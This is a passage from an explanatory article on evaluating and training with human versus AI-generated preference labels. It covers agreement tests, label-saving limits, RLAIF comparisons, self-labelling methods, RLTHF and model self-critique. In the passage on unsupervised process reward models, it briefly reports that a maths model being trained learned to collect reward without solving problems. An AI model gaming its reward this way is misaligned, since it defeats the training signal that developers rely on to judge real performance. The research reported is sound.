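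On MultiPref, a set of human preferences between model answers, the labellers' agreement was only 0.28, so the allowed loss was 0.1 × 0.72, or about 0.07. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.33, while replacing one with GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and most of the models were far newer than those in the original experiment. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. No model passed on a dataset about persuasion.

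A pass means little if the human labelers barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1, because replacing one random label with another changes nothing. Several real preference datasets were in that range, including one of generated videos with agreement of 0.04. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Above that level, passing seemed to track accuracy on the one dataset where they could check, which used photographs with known contents. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

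### How many human labels a judge can save

Sometimes a developer needs only an average, such as how often a new model's answers beat the old one's, and not a label for each pair. Prediction-powered inference estimates that average by combining many cheap model labels with a few human ones. It treats the human labels as the truth, so it doesn't test whether people add information. It shows how far a model judge can reduce the number of human labels needed.

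The estimate is the judge's average on N pairs without human labels, plus a correction from n pairs that have both labels:

estimate = average(judge) + average(human − judge).

Suppose an AI judge prefers the new model's answer on 60 per cent of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs, the judge prefers it on 58 per cent and people prefer it on 52 per cent. The judge's figure is 6 points higher than people's, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 pairs is 54 per cent. This correction doesn't require knowing why the judge is biased.

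The uncertainty of the estimate has two parts:

variance = Var(judge)/N + Var(human − judge)/n.

More model labels shrink the first term, but the second depends on n, the number of human labels. If the judge and people differ on 16 per cent of the pairs, the standard error is 1.8 points, compared with 2.2 from the 500 human labels alone. The developer can reduce it further by taking a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the human-only one. With the best weight, about two thirds on the corrected estimate, the standard error falls to 1.7 points, the same as 900 human labels alone would give.

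Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, work out how far this can go. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. However many model labels there are, they can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²).

In the example, ρ is 0.68 and the limit is 1.9. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can exceed this limit with yes-or-no scores and random sampling. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. In that case, the judge can't save more than half of the human labels.

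A judge that errs as often as a good model has trouble finding the model's few mistakes. Suppose a new model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge misjudges 100 of its answers. If the judge misses 50 of the 100 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, its labels have a correlation of 0.44 with the correct labels, and using them is equivalent to having only about 25 per cent more human labels. If it instead catches every wrong answer but rejects 100 right ones, the gain is at most 80 per cent.

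A high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will save human labels. A judge that approves 95 per cent of these answers without reading them agrees with the truth on 86 per cent, but its verdicts have zero correlation with the truth, so it saves none.

In experiments with models from 2024, the possible gain stayed below two in almost every case. With yes-or-no scores, the exception was flagship models judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the possible gain came close to two for some models. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no scores raised it somewhat, but not above two for the strongest models.

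The limit of two may not apply if judging is much easier than answering, or if the developer can train a specialised judge, because the judge may then make far fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates. Under Dorner and colleagues' more general bound, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three quarters of the human labels. Sampling some kinds of pairs more heavily can also slightly reduce the number of human labels needed. The same mathematics applies to crowd workers who stand in for experts, so a crowd that is less accurate than the model it evaluates can save at most half of the expert labels.

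### How the test can mislead

Most mistakes in the agreed-against-disputed test come from labels that are less independent than they seem. The table shows how four of these mistakes would affect the example, in which the model is right on about 80 per cent of all pairs.

| Mistake | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| The outside criterion repeats half of the model's errors | 27 points | 13.5 points |
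| Experts follow a human label they have seen on one pair in five | 0 points | 20 points |
| Experts follow a model label they have seen on one pair in five | 27 points | 22 points |
| Labellers submit the model's verdict on half the pairs | 27 points | 21 points |

The first mistake is easy to make when experts are scarce. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which tested judges of code quality, human experts scored 15 of the 54 test cases, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. Every judge and agent in the experiment belonged to the same model family. The paper lists both facts as limitations. A developer who tested human labels against scores like these would count people as wrong where they corrected an error that the whole family makes. A panel of models from other companies would reduce the problem but not remove it, since their errors are correlated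 too. It is better to have 100 audits by people or by running code than 1,000 by a related model.

Experts who see the labels can distort the result even more, because they can create a gap between agreed and disputed pairs where none exists. In the table's second row, the human labels are useless, but the experts' deference makes the model look right on 84 per cent of agreed pairs and 64 per cent of disputed ones. The experts, like the labellers, should judge without seeing any labels, and agreed and disputed pairs should be mixed together. Even knowing that a pair is disputed could make them look harder for a fault in one group than in the other.

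Labellers who consult the judge's own model make human feedback look less informative than it could be. If they consult a different, stronger model, their labels may add a good deal to the judge's, and the developer will mistakenly credit people with knowledge that came from a chatbot. Adding the stronger model's labels to the regression should reveal this, because most of the human labels' advantage would disappear.

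Leaving out difficult pairs can distort the result in either direction. If the model is right on nearly every easy pair, people have little to add on those pairs, and the developer may miss what they could add on the hard ones. Expert labels can also look better than they are if the criterion uses only the experts' most confident verdicts, as it did in TASTE. Such a test would provide little evidence about the pairs on which experts are unsure. The developer should keep the hard pairs in the sample and report how many the criterion could not settle.

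A real gap may not come from expertise. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) examines whether college advisers' actions are related to students' later results after accounting for the data available to an algorithm. According to the paper, such a relationship is necessary for expertise but does not prove it, because something irrelevant may be connected with both the action and the outcome. In preference data, the labellers and the expert panel may share a liking for confident prose. The labels would then predict the panel's verdicts even if nobody had noticed which answer was true.

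Choosing an answer can also change the outcome used to judge it. If the criterion is whether a user was still satisfied with the chosen answer a month later, choosing it may have made the user more committed to it. *Discretion in the Loop* recommends looking for direct evidence that people used information the algorithm lacked. A developer could take fifty pairs where the human and model labels disagreed and the outcome favoured the human label, then read the labellers' reasons. If a labeller mentions a broken database query or a closed bridge, the developer can check that fact.

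## Training on human labels, model labels or both

A few hundred audited pairs can show that human labels contain information the model's judgement lacks, but that information may not affect the trained model. The pairs on which humans and the model disagree may be too few to change what a reward model learns, or the disagreements may depend on details that rarely matter for new prompts. To find out, a developer has to train models on different labels and compare the results.

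### Four datasets from the same pairs

The datasets should contain the same prompts and answers, so that they differ only in the labels on disputed pairs. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs, a model that labels 80 per cent of them correctly, and people who each label 70 per cent correctly, all with independent errors, as in the earlier example.

| Dataset | Labels | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | The model's label on every pair | 80% |
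| Human only | One person's label on every pair | 70% |
| Both | The model's label, reversed on the 1,700 pairs where two people both disagree with it | 82.6% |
| Placebo | The model's label, reversed on 1,700 pairs chosen at random | 69.8% |

Most studies train on only the first two datasets. In this example, the human-only labels would probably produce the worse model, so the developer might conclude that human feedback adds nothing, even though the third dataset is the best of the four.

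A tie between training on human labels and training on model labels would not show whether the human labels add information. If a person and the model were each right on 75 per cent of pairs, with independent errors, their labels would be equally good for training. Yet they would be right 90 per cent of the time where they agreed, and each would be right only half the time where they differed. Both sets of labels are needed to tell where they agree.

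The placebo reverses some of the model's labels at random to test whether it matters which labels people reverse. Reversing labels makes a dataset noisier, and a little noise can help by keeping a reward model from becoming overconfident. If the combined labels beat the model's labels but do no better than the placebo, people's changes helped only by adding noise. The random reversals should fall on pairs where the model's confidence was similar to its confidence on the pairs people reversed. Otherwise, the combined labels may beat the placebo only because people reversed labels on harder pairs.

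Graded labels allow a stricter version of this test. The developer keeps the model's choice on every pair, but gives it a weight of 0.90 where one person agrees and 0.63 where that person disagrees. In the placebo, the model's choices are also kept, but the same two weights are assigned at random in the same proportions. The two datasets differ only in which pairs get which weight, so only the person's knowledge of where the model might be wrong can explain a difference in results.

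The gain may be small even if it is real. When errors are random, the training value of a label grows roughly in proportion to (2q − 1)², where q is the label's accuracy. Raising accuracy from 80 to 82.6 per cent multiplies that value by (0.652/0.6)², or 1.18, so the 20,000 human labels behind the combined dataset would be worth about as much as 18 per cent more pairs with model labels, which would usually cost far less. This calculation does not hold for systematic errors, because they recur on every new pair. A developer who can produce extra pairs cheaply should therefore train a fifth model with as many extra model-labelled pairs as the money for human labels would buy.

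### How many comparisons a result needs

The trained models answer new prompts, and an evaluator picks the better of each two answers. A win rate of 50 per cent means that neither model is better. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true win rate p, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a developer needs about

n = ((0.98 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

comparisons. For a win rate of 53 per cent this is (1.40/0.03)², or about 2,200. A 55 per cent win rate needs only about 780, while 51 per cent needs nearly 20,000. Each comparison has to use a different prompt. Three raters who judge the same two answers make that comparison more reliable, but they don't turn it into three.

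More comparisons don't reduce the random variation between training runs. Two runs on identical labels produce different models because the random seed changes the order of the data and the answers sampled during training. Suppose this moves the win rate by about 2 points either way. With one model per dataset and 2,200 comparisons, the standard error is 2.3 points, and a result of 53 per cent could easily be chance. With five models per dataset and the same 2,200 comparisons split into 440 for each matched pair of models, the standard error falls to 1.4 points.

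The evaluator must also be unrelated to the labelling model, or preference leakage will favour the model-labelled dataset. The human-labelled dataset gets the same advantage if the people who labelled it also evaluate the results. The safest evaluation uses correct answers or an expert panel that supplied none of the labels.

### When human and model labels tie

In the best-known comparison, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) trained a small PaLM 2 model to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful or harmless replies. They had a much larger PaLM 2 model label the pairs in existing human preference datasets, then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the larger model's labels. They used each reward model to train the small model. In the two dialogue tasks, the human and model labels differed on about three pairs in ten.

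| Task and measure | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, wins over the starting model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies, wins over the starting model | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless replies, share rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the model trained on model labels to the one trained on human labels 50 per cent of the time for summaries and 52 per cent for helpful replies. Adjusted for length, the figures were 47 and 50 per cent.

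These results look like ties, but the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The paper's human evaluation covered about 2,000 prompts in total, split among many comparisons. A head-to-head comparison using 500 of them would have a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, so a result of 52 per cent would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 48 to 56 per cent. Only the harmlessness result, which favoured model labels, was statistically significant.

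Lee and colleagues also trained a summariser on both kinds of label. It beat the starting model 71 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for a summariser trained on human labels alone, and won 48 per cent of direct comparisons with that human-label version. Neither difference was significant. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether one kind of label adds to the other, but the researchers only pooled the two datasets. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, two opposite labels of equal weight on the same pair cancel out and push the score difference towards zero. Pooling therefore tends to discard the disputed pairs, although it may be better to give more weight to whichever judge is more often right. The researchers suggest other combinations, such as training on model labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved model's answers.

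The same experiment shows why a developer should test the models trained with each reward model, as well as the reward models themselves. On all three tasks, the reward model trained on human labels was better at predicting people's choices on new pairs (79.3 against 74.2 per cent for summaries), yet the summariser trained with it was no better than the one trained using model labels. Another test compared model labels produced with two prompts. The reward model from the simpler prompt predicted people's choices better, by 77.9 to 74.2 per cent, but people preferred the summaries from the other prompt's summariser 59 per cent of the time. Only one summariser was trained for each prompt, so some of that preference may be due to chance.

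A large PaLM 2 model judging a small one's answers is not self-evaluation, and the large model probably had knowledge that the small one lacked. For helpful replies, however, Lee and colleagues also had a copy of the small model score answers from 1 to 10 during training. The trained model beat the starting model 66 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the model trained with human labels did. The two methods also differed in how they used the judgements, because the copy's scores went straight into training without a reward model, and nobody compared the two trained models head to head.

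### What the starting model contributes

How much a model improves in training depends on how weak it was at the start, so the improvement doesn't by itself measure the value of the preference labels. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues examined a training method that was popular in 2024. Developers fine-tuned an open model on answers from GPT-3.5, the "teacher", and then trained it on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4, the "critic". The second stage often raised win rates by more than ten percentage points.

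The researchers also fine-tuned the same open models on GPT-4's answers, without preference labels, and this worked as well as the two-stage recipe or better. When they started the two-stage recipe from GPT-4's answers, GPT-4's labels added little. So a good part of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from making up for a weak teacher model.

It is less certain how much of the gains came from the weaker teacher. The paper's abstract attributes them "virtually entirely" to it, while the later discussion says "partially". "Partially" is safer because GPT-4 was both critic and evaluator, and preference leakage tends to be much stronger when a model has trained on the judge's answers than on its labels.

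Sharma and colleagues had no dataset with human labels, so they couldn't test whether those labels would have added anything. Given their result, a fair comparison should start every arm from a model already fine-tuned on the best answers available. If the starting model is weak, human and model labels may both produce a large improvement that fine-tuning on better answers would also have produced, and a small difference between the two kinds of label will be hard to detect.

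How much labels can help also depends on the quality of the answers in the pairs. In one simulation, a student mostly gave answers around the 40th percentile of quality and a teacher around the 80th. Training on correctly ranked pairs improved the student, but it still did much worse than a student that only imitated the teacher, because the pairs contained too few good answers. If both answers in most pairs are poor, a perfect labeller and a mediocre one may produce similar models, so a tie between them would be little evidence of how good either labeller is.

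Some base models also respond to labels much less than others. Mistral 7B won about 70 per cent of its comparisons whether the training pairs contained its own answers or Llama 7B's, whereas Llama 7B won fewer than 50 per cent with either set. A developer should therefore compare human and model labels on the model it intends to train.

### Labels that a model finds coherent

In these experiments, a stronger model usually supplied the labels. Wen and colleagues, whose method failed on the poems about the sun, let a pretrained model label pairs for itself. The method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for the set of labels with the highest score

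U = α · (sum of log-probabilities) − (number of contradictions).

Each log-probability measures how likely one label is under the model, given all the other labelled pairs. Suppose the data include the claims that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests. Labelling both "true" makes each label easier to predict from the other. The score is lower if one is "true" and the other "false", because the labels then don't seem to follow a single idea of harmlessness. The weight α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

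Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step:

1. Give a few pairs, typically eight, random labels and remove any contradictions.
2. Pick another pair. It may already have a label, which allows the search to correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the highest score.
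5. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by d, keep the change anyway with probability e^(−d/T).

T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and declines. At first, the search keeps a change that lowers the score by 2 82 per cent of the time, but after 4,000 steps it does so only about 16 per cent of the time. Accepting such changes early helps the search recover from bad initial labels. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell only moderately. The rule against contradictions matters more for preference data. Without it, the search almost always ended by giving every pair the same label.

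The researchers used the method to label about 2,000 preference pairs from Alpaca, a public dataset, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on the labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca's human labels, one per pair. The self-labelled version picked the better answer on 68.0 per cent of test pairs, and the human-labelled version on 65.5 per cent. Labels from GPT-4o gave 65.2 per cent. Each score is an average over three runs, which varied by less than a point, but this variation doesn't include the uncertainty from testing on only 933 pairs.

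The test used the majority vote of four people as its standard, so it was hardly biased towards the model. But the vote removed many of the individual mistakes and unusual preferences that remained in the single human labels used for training. The result is good evidence that a model can predict general taste better than it would learn to from single crowd workers' labels. It doesn't show that those workers had no information to add, because no version was trained on both human and model labels.

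Wen and colleagues included a control for label accuracy, which is rare. They randomly altered a set of labels until it was exactly as accurate as the model's own, then gave each set to Llama models as examples in a prompt. The model's labels worked substantially better every time. The researchers suspect this is because those labels fit the model's understanding of the task. The model's errors at least agree with one another, whereas a random error contradicts the examples around it.

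This placebo tests something different from the four-dataset design. It shows that one set of labels can train a better model than another equally accurate set, so a developer can't choose between them on accuracy alone. It doesn't show how real human errors compare, because people don't err at random either. They may repeatedly overlook the same factual mistake, and a model can learn that pattern as easily as the pattern in its own errors.

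### Claude 4 Sonnet and the harder tasks

The same researchers tried the method on a much stronger model. Using 5,000 pairs of the kind Anthropic uses to train its assistants, they trained one reward model on production-grade human labels and another on labels from the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet. Because the examples were too long to all fit in one prompt, they split the pairs into groups, fine-tuned the pretrained model on all but one group, and had it relabel the group left out. They then used each reward model to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

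The two assistants got the same average score. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. It also trained faster, at 2.5 times the speed on chat. The researchers suspect that human labels are better for tasks with clear right answers.

The grader was a production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus. It belongs to the same family as the labelling model, so its scores may reflect that model's preferences, which would favour the assistant trained on model labels. They may also reflect the preferences of the people who label Anthropic's production data, which would favour the assistant trained on human labels. Only one assistant was trained with each reward model, so the tie is approximate.

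Results were more mixed in an appendix to the same paper, where Wen and colleagues tested the reward models themselves on RewardBench, a public set of preference pairs with known labels, so no Claude model had to grade anything. With 5,000 pairs, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on human labels was better on average than the one trained on the model's own labels. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, most reward models were close to guessing, but the human-label model was right 66 per cent of the time. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, training on the model's own labels worked slightly better than training on human ones.

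The stronger model gained more from human labels than the weaker one, Haiku. It may have learned something from them that Haiku could not, or good labels may matter most on problems that only a strong model has a chance of judging. Developers shouldn't assume that human labels steadily lose value as a model improves.

The number of labels also matters. Sonnet trained on 5,000 self-labelled pairs beat Sonnet trained on only 512 human labels by 6 per cent, and Haiku's self-labelled version won by 15 per cent. A developer who can afford few human labels may do better by having the model label many more pairs, even if the same number of human labels would work better.

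The Claude assistant trained without human labels fell behind in mathematics, but another experiment found no such gap. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained models to score each step of a solution rather than choose between two answers. They trained two versions on the same solutions and from the same base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one with the dataset's step-by-step labels and the other without any labels.

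The unlabelled version uses the model's own probabilities to locate the first error in a solution. For each candidate step j, the method writes a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after step j, then adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to those signs. If the model assigns a probability of 90 per cent to a plus after each of steps one and two, and 70 per cent to a minus after step three, the score for a first error at step three is ln 0.9 + ln 0.9 + ln 0.7, or −0.57. Several marked solutions share one prompt, so the marks on earlier solutions influence the scores of later ones, much as other labels do in the coherence method.

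Each version then picked the best of eight answers to mathematics problems. The unlabelled version picked a correct answer 60.1 per cent of the time and the labelled version 60.0 per cent, averaged over three benchmarks and three runs. The picks were graded against the correct answers, so the evaluator could not have favoured either version. But this test hardly separates good scorers from poor ones. Eight other models trained with labels all got between 60.0 and 60.8 per cent right, while a perfect scorer would have got 69.1 per cent.

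The difference was clearer in reinforcement learning. When the labelled version supplied the reward for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training collapsed within 50 steps because the model learned to collect reward without solving problems. Training with the unlabelled version lasted the whole run. With a smaller model, the labelled version lasted several hundred steps, and its last usable result averaged 45.8 per cent on the three benchmarks, against 47.3 per cent for the unlabelled version. With a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model, both versions eventually failed.

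It is too early to blame the human labels, because the training methods also differed. The labelled version was fitted to fixed labels, while the other was trained by reinforcement learning with a term that discourages overconfidence. Gadetsky and colleagues don't claim to have fully explained the difference. Fitting the model's own labels in the ordinary way would help separate the effect of the labels from that of the training method. No version combined human and model labels.

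Reward models with similar benchmark scores can also differ in what they have learned. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small scoring layers on separate halves of a set of deliberately altered image captions. The two got similar scores on a general benchmark but differed by 6.4 points when judging which captions described things that weren't in the image. The experiment used no human preference labels in training, but it still gives a reason to compare models on the tasks where people might know more, as well as on average scores.

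### Whether people or their tools supplied the information

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking result in favour of human judgement. The team at Skywork AI started with a reward model trained on a small, carefully built dataset and added preference pairs from public sources. The average benchmark score rose by 2.3 points over the starting model when people decided which extra pairs to keep, but by only 0.1 when language models decided.

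This comparison is between filters, so the two datasets contain different pairs. Annotators prioritized pairs with an objective answer and little controversy, and they discarded a pair if they couldn't tell which answer was better. Some of the 2.3 points may therefore come from training on clearer pairs. A comparison with randomly chosen pairs, matched in number and kind, would have shown how much.

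A separate test varied what the annotators had to work with. The starting model scored 71.0.

| What annotators could use | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also model-written guidance on what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and other tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The same annotators worked on three different sets of pairs with a similar mix of tasks. Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so differences between the sets could explain the entire 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators. The gain from annotators with tools is much too large to explain this way.

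The annotators' tools included many of the best language models of the time, such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Annotators had to check factual claims with a search engine and check code by having a model run it. For many objective pairs, models judged the answers in advance and the annotator read their judgments. The rules forbade relying entirely on a model, and a person made every final decision, but a "human label" here means one that a person produced with the help of a search engine and several models.

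Liu and colleagues would have needed a fourth condition, in which a model used the same tools without supervision, to find out what the person contributed. Their filtering test doesn't provide that comparison because it covers the first round of the project, and its model labellers came from an early list of ordinary chat and reasoning models. Models with web search were added only at the end.

The researchers did measure how often different labellers reproduced the labels on pairs that people had already verified.

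| Who labels | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| People and models together | 87% | 77% |

On subjective pairs, people did 13 points better than models, and model help added one more point. On objective pairs, people did six points better than models, and model help added another six. If these figures are right, people supplied most of the information about taste, while model help supplied much of the information about facts. But both people and models were scored against the project's own human labels, which favours people. Fewer than twenty annotators took part, including some of the paper's authors, so the subjective labels may reflect the tastes of a small group.

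Liu and colleagues found models more efficient and reliable than their annotators on mathematics and code. For some pairs that only a domain expert could judge, they considered models with tools the only practical alternative to hiring expensive experts. They reported that fully automatic labelling had not given satisfactory results, and that they could not afford to try it at scale with the best reasoning models. Those models have since improved a great deal, so the 0.1-point gain from model filtering in 2025 is a poor guide to what a current model with search and a code runner would achieve.

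The project also used human labels to guide models on pairs that no person had seen. Showing the model labellers similar human-labelled pairs as examples raised the score by 0.9 points over model labelling without them. In the final stage, the researchers reversed the labels on some pairs the filters had rejected and added those pairs to the training data. This raised the average score of the 8-billion-parameter reward model from 85.8 to 88.6. Models made those corrections, but with help from a reward model trained on human labels. A comparison that counts only the pairs people labelled would leave out this indirect contribution of human labels.

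### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they mean different things by "human labels".

| Comparison | Human labels | Evaluator | Better labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, summaries | Existing research dataset | People | No clear difference |
| PaLM 2, harmless replies | Existing research dataset | People | Model |
| Llama, Alpaca | One crowd worker per pair | Majority of four people | Model |
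| Claude 4 Sonnet, assistant | Production-grade | Related reward model | No clear difference |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, reward model | Production-grade | Public benchmark | Human |
| Skywork, filtering | People with tools | Public benchmarks | Human |
| Qwen2.5, mathematical steps | Expert labels on each step | Correct answers | No clear difference |

The two results that favour human labels used either production-grade labels or annotators who had search engines and strong models to help them. On Alpaca, where model labels did better, a single crowd worker chose each human label. Label quality can't be the whole explanation, because experts provided the step labels in the mathematics experiment and these still brought no clear gain. The model in that experiment may already have contained most of the relevant knowledge, and the best-of-eight test would not have shown a small difference.

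Which labels are better also depends on the outside criterion. A model has an advantage when the standard is majority taste, as on Alpaca, and less of one when it can't solve the problem that the answers address, as on the difficult parts of RewardBench. On some tasks, people know less than the model. When Wen and colleagues asked five annotators which of two blog posts a man had written, the annotators were right only 60 per cent of the time on the test pairs, so buying more of their labels would have added mostly noise. A model trained on its own labels reached 80 per cent.

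Most of these experiments test human labels as a replacement for model labels, but a developer who already has model labels wants to know what human labels would add. Only the PaLM 2 summaries experiment trained on both kinds of label for the same pairs, and it combined them crudely. None of the experiments reversed a matching number of model labels at random for comparison, so even if combining the labels had worked, it would be unclear whether people had picked the right ones to change.

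Training costs alone don't explain the gap. Gadetsky's labelled reward model took about four and a quarter hours to train on eight GPUs, so four datasets with five runs each would occupy a similar machine for about 85 hours. Training assistants with the resulting reward models takes longer. A developer could limit this to the datasets that look promising, although selecting by reward-model accuracy led to the wrong summariser at Google. Evaluation may cost more than training. At a dollar per judgement, 2,200 comparisons with three raters each cost $6,600 for every two datasets the developer wants to tell apart.

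## Choosing which pairs people should label

Suppose a model has labelled 10,000 pairs, 2,000 of them wrongly, and the developer can afford to replace 1,000 of its labels with human ones, which are right 90 per cent of the time. If the developer picks pairs at random, about 200 of the 1,000 will have wrong model labels. People will correct 180 of those but mislabel 80 of the 800 pairs the model got right, for a net gain of 100 correct labels. If the developer can find 1,000 pairs on which the model is wrong half the time, people will correct 450 labels and mislabel 50 pairs the model got right, for a net gain of 400.

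| People's accuracy | Net gain from random pairs | Net gain where the model is wrong half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +100 | +400 |
| 75% | −50 | +250 |

All four results follow from one formula:

net gain = n(q − a),

where n is the number of human labels, q is people's accuracy on the chosen pairs and a is the model's accuracy on the same pairs. People who are right 75 per cent of the time are worse than this model overall, so spreading their labels at random damages the dataset. They are still far better than a coin flip, which is all the model offers on the doubtful pairs.

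Targeting can also fail, because pairs that are hard for a model are often hard for people. If people's accuracy on the doubtful pairs drops from 90 to 60 per cent, the gain in the formula falls from 400 to 100, no better than random placement. The model may also be unsure because the two answers are equally good, and then a person can only guess too. A developer should therefore look for pairs with the largest gap between people's accuracy (q) and the model's (a), which may not be the pairs the model is least sure about. If a model is right on 65 per cent of some legal questions and a lawyer is right on 90 per cent, 100 labels gain 25 corrections. The model is less sure about near-identical greetings, but 100 labels there gain nothing. Giving raters search tools can widen the gap by raising q.

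### RLTHF and the doubtful region

The developer doesn't know in advance which labels are wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find likely candidates:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following a short description of the task and of what makes a good answer.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels.
3. For each pair, they take the reward model's score for the answer GPT-4o preferred, subtract its score for the other answer, and sort the pairs by the difference.
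4. They reverse the labels at the very bottom of the list automatically and send people the doubtful pairs just above them.
5. They build a new training set from the human labels, each repeated four times, and the model labels with large positive differences. They leave out many of the pairs in between.
6. They train a new reward model on this set, sort the pairs again and repeat.

Sorting helps because a reward model mostly learns patterns that many labels share. If GPT-4o usually prefers accurate summaries but once chose a summary with an invented detail, the reward model may score that summary 0.4 and the other 1.9. The difference of −1.5 suggests that the label may be wrong. A difference near zero means that the reward model rates the two answers about equally.

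Xu and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF (161,000 pairs of assistant answers) and TL;DR (93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts). They ran the rounds on a quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the whole dataset. The human labels covered 6 per cent of HH-RLHF, or about 9,700 pairs, and 7 per cent of TL;DR, or about 6,500. The table shows how often a model trained on each set of labels beat the starting model, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

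| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF did slightly better than full human annotation with 6 to 7 per cent of the labels. But the experiment collected no new human labels, and instead used existing dataset labels that the researchers had altered. They trained a reward model on the original human labels, reversed every label it disagreed with (25 per cent in HH-RLHF and 20 per cent in TL;DR), and treated the resulting labels as correct.

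The researchers altered the original labels because mistakes in them tend to fall among the hard pairs that RLTHF selects, so the method would have collected unusually many of them. The altered labels also produced better models. The model trained on HH-RLHF won 55.7 per cent of its comparisons with the altered labels, against 51.0 per cent with the original ones.

Still, the substitution doesn't test how accurately real people label the most doubtful pairs, which is the hardest part. The stand-in people were always right by the experiment's own standard, so q was 100 per cent even on those pairs. Real people would make mistakes there, and RLTHF would repeat each mistake four times in the training set. The reversals also removed human choices that a reward model could not predict. Many of these choices were surely misclicks, but some may have reflected a fact or wish that only the person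 knew.

The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the right pairs either. In a separate test that began with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of the full method raised the reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0 to 87.7 per cent. Accuracy was 75.7 per cent without any human labels, and only 75.8 per cent with targeted human labels but without repeating them or leaving out dubious model labels. The random baseline in the table mixed human labels in with GPT-4o's but did neither of these things, so RLTHF's lead over it comes from the whole procedure. A fairer baseline would have repeated the random human labels and cleaned the remaining data in the same way.

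### Can a model find its own mistakes?

Asking a model which labels look wrong is simpler than training a reward model, and the most convenient critic is the model that produced the labels. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on classification tasks with known answers, which are easier to check than preference pairs. In one task, GPT-4o answered 940 yes-or-no questions about medical images and got about 283 wrong. A critic then saw each image, question and answer, reasoned in writing, and estimated the probability that the answer was wrong.

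Reviewers could check 283 answers, enough to find every error if a critic picked the answers perfectly. Checking 283 answers at random found 85 errors. Checking the 283 most suspicious answers according to GPT-4o's self-criticism found 160, and using critics from five other model families found between 149 and 170. If reviewers correct every error they see, choosing answers by self-criticism raises label accuracy from 70 to 87 per cent, while random checking raises it to 79 per cent.

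GPT-4o evidently had information about its mistakes that it had not used when answering. This is compatible with the finding that strong models usually vote for their own wrong answers, because a critic can rate an answer as probably right and still give it a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, while giving most other answers 2 per cent. To direct human effort, the critic only has to rank wrong answers as more suspect than right ones. The prompt didn't tell GPT-4o that the answers were its own, which may have helped.

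Self-criticism worked much less well on some other tasks. The next table gives the number of errors found, calculated from the review budgets and false alarms that Lin and colleagues report.

| Task | Labels reviewed | Random checking | Self-criticism | Best other critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical image questions | 283 | 85 | 160 | 170 |
| Irony in tweets | 967 | 327 | 376 | 512 |
| Car models in photographs | 778 | 74 | 184 | 264 |

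On the tweets, self-criticism found only about 50 more errors than random checking, while the best other critic found 185 more. Choosing the best of five critics after the fact favours the other critic a little, but can hardly explain so large a gap. A model that misses a joke when labelling a tweet may well miss it again when checking the label. On the medical questions, GPT-4o's self-criticism was about as informative as criticism from another model.

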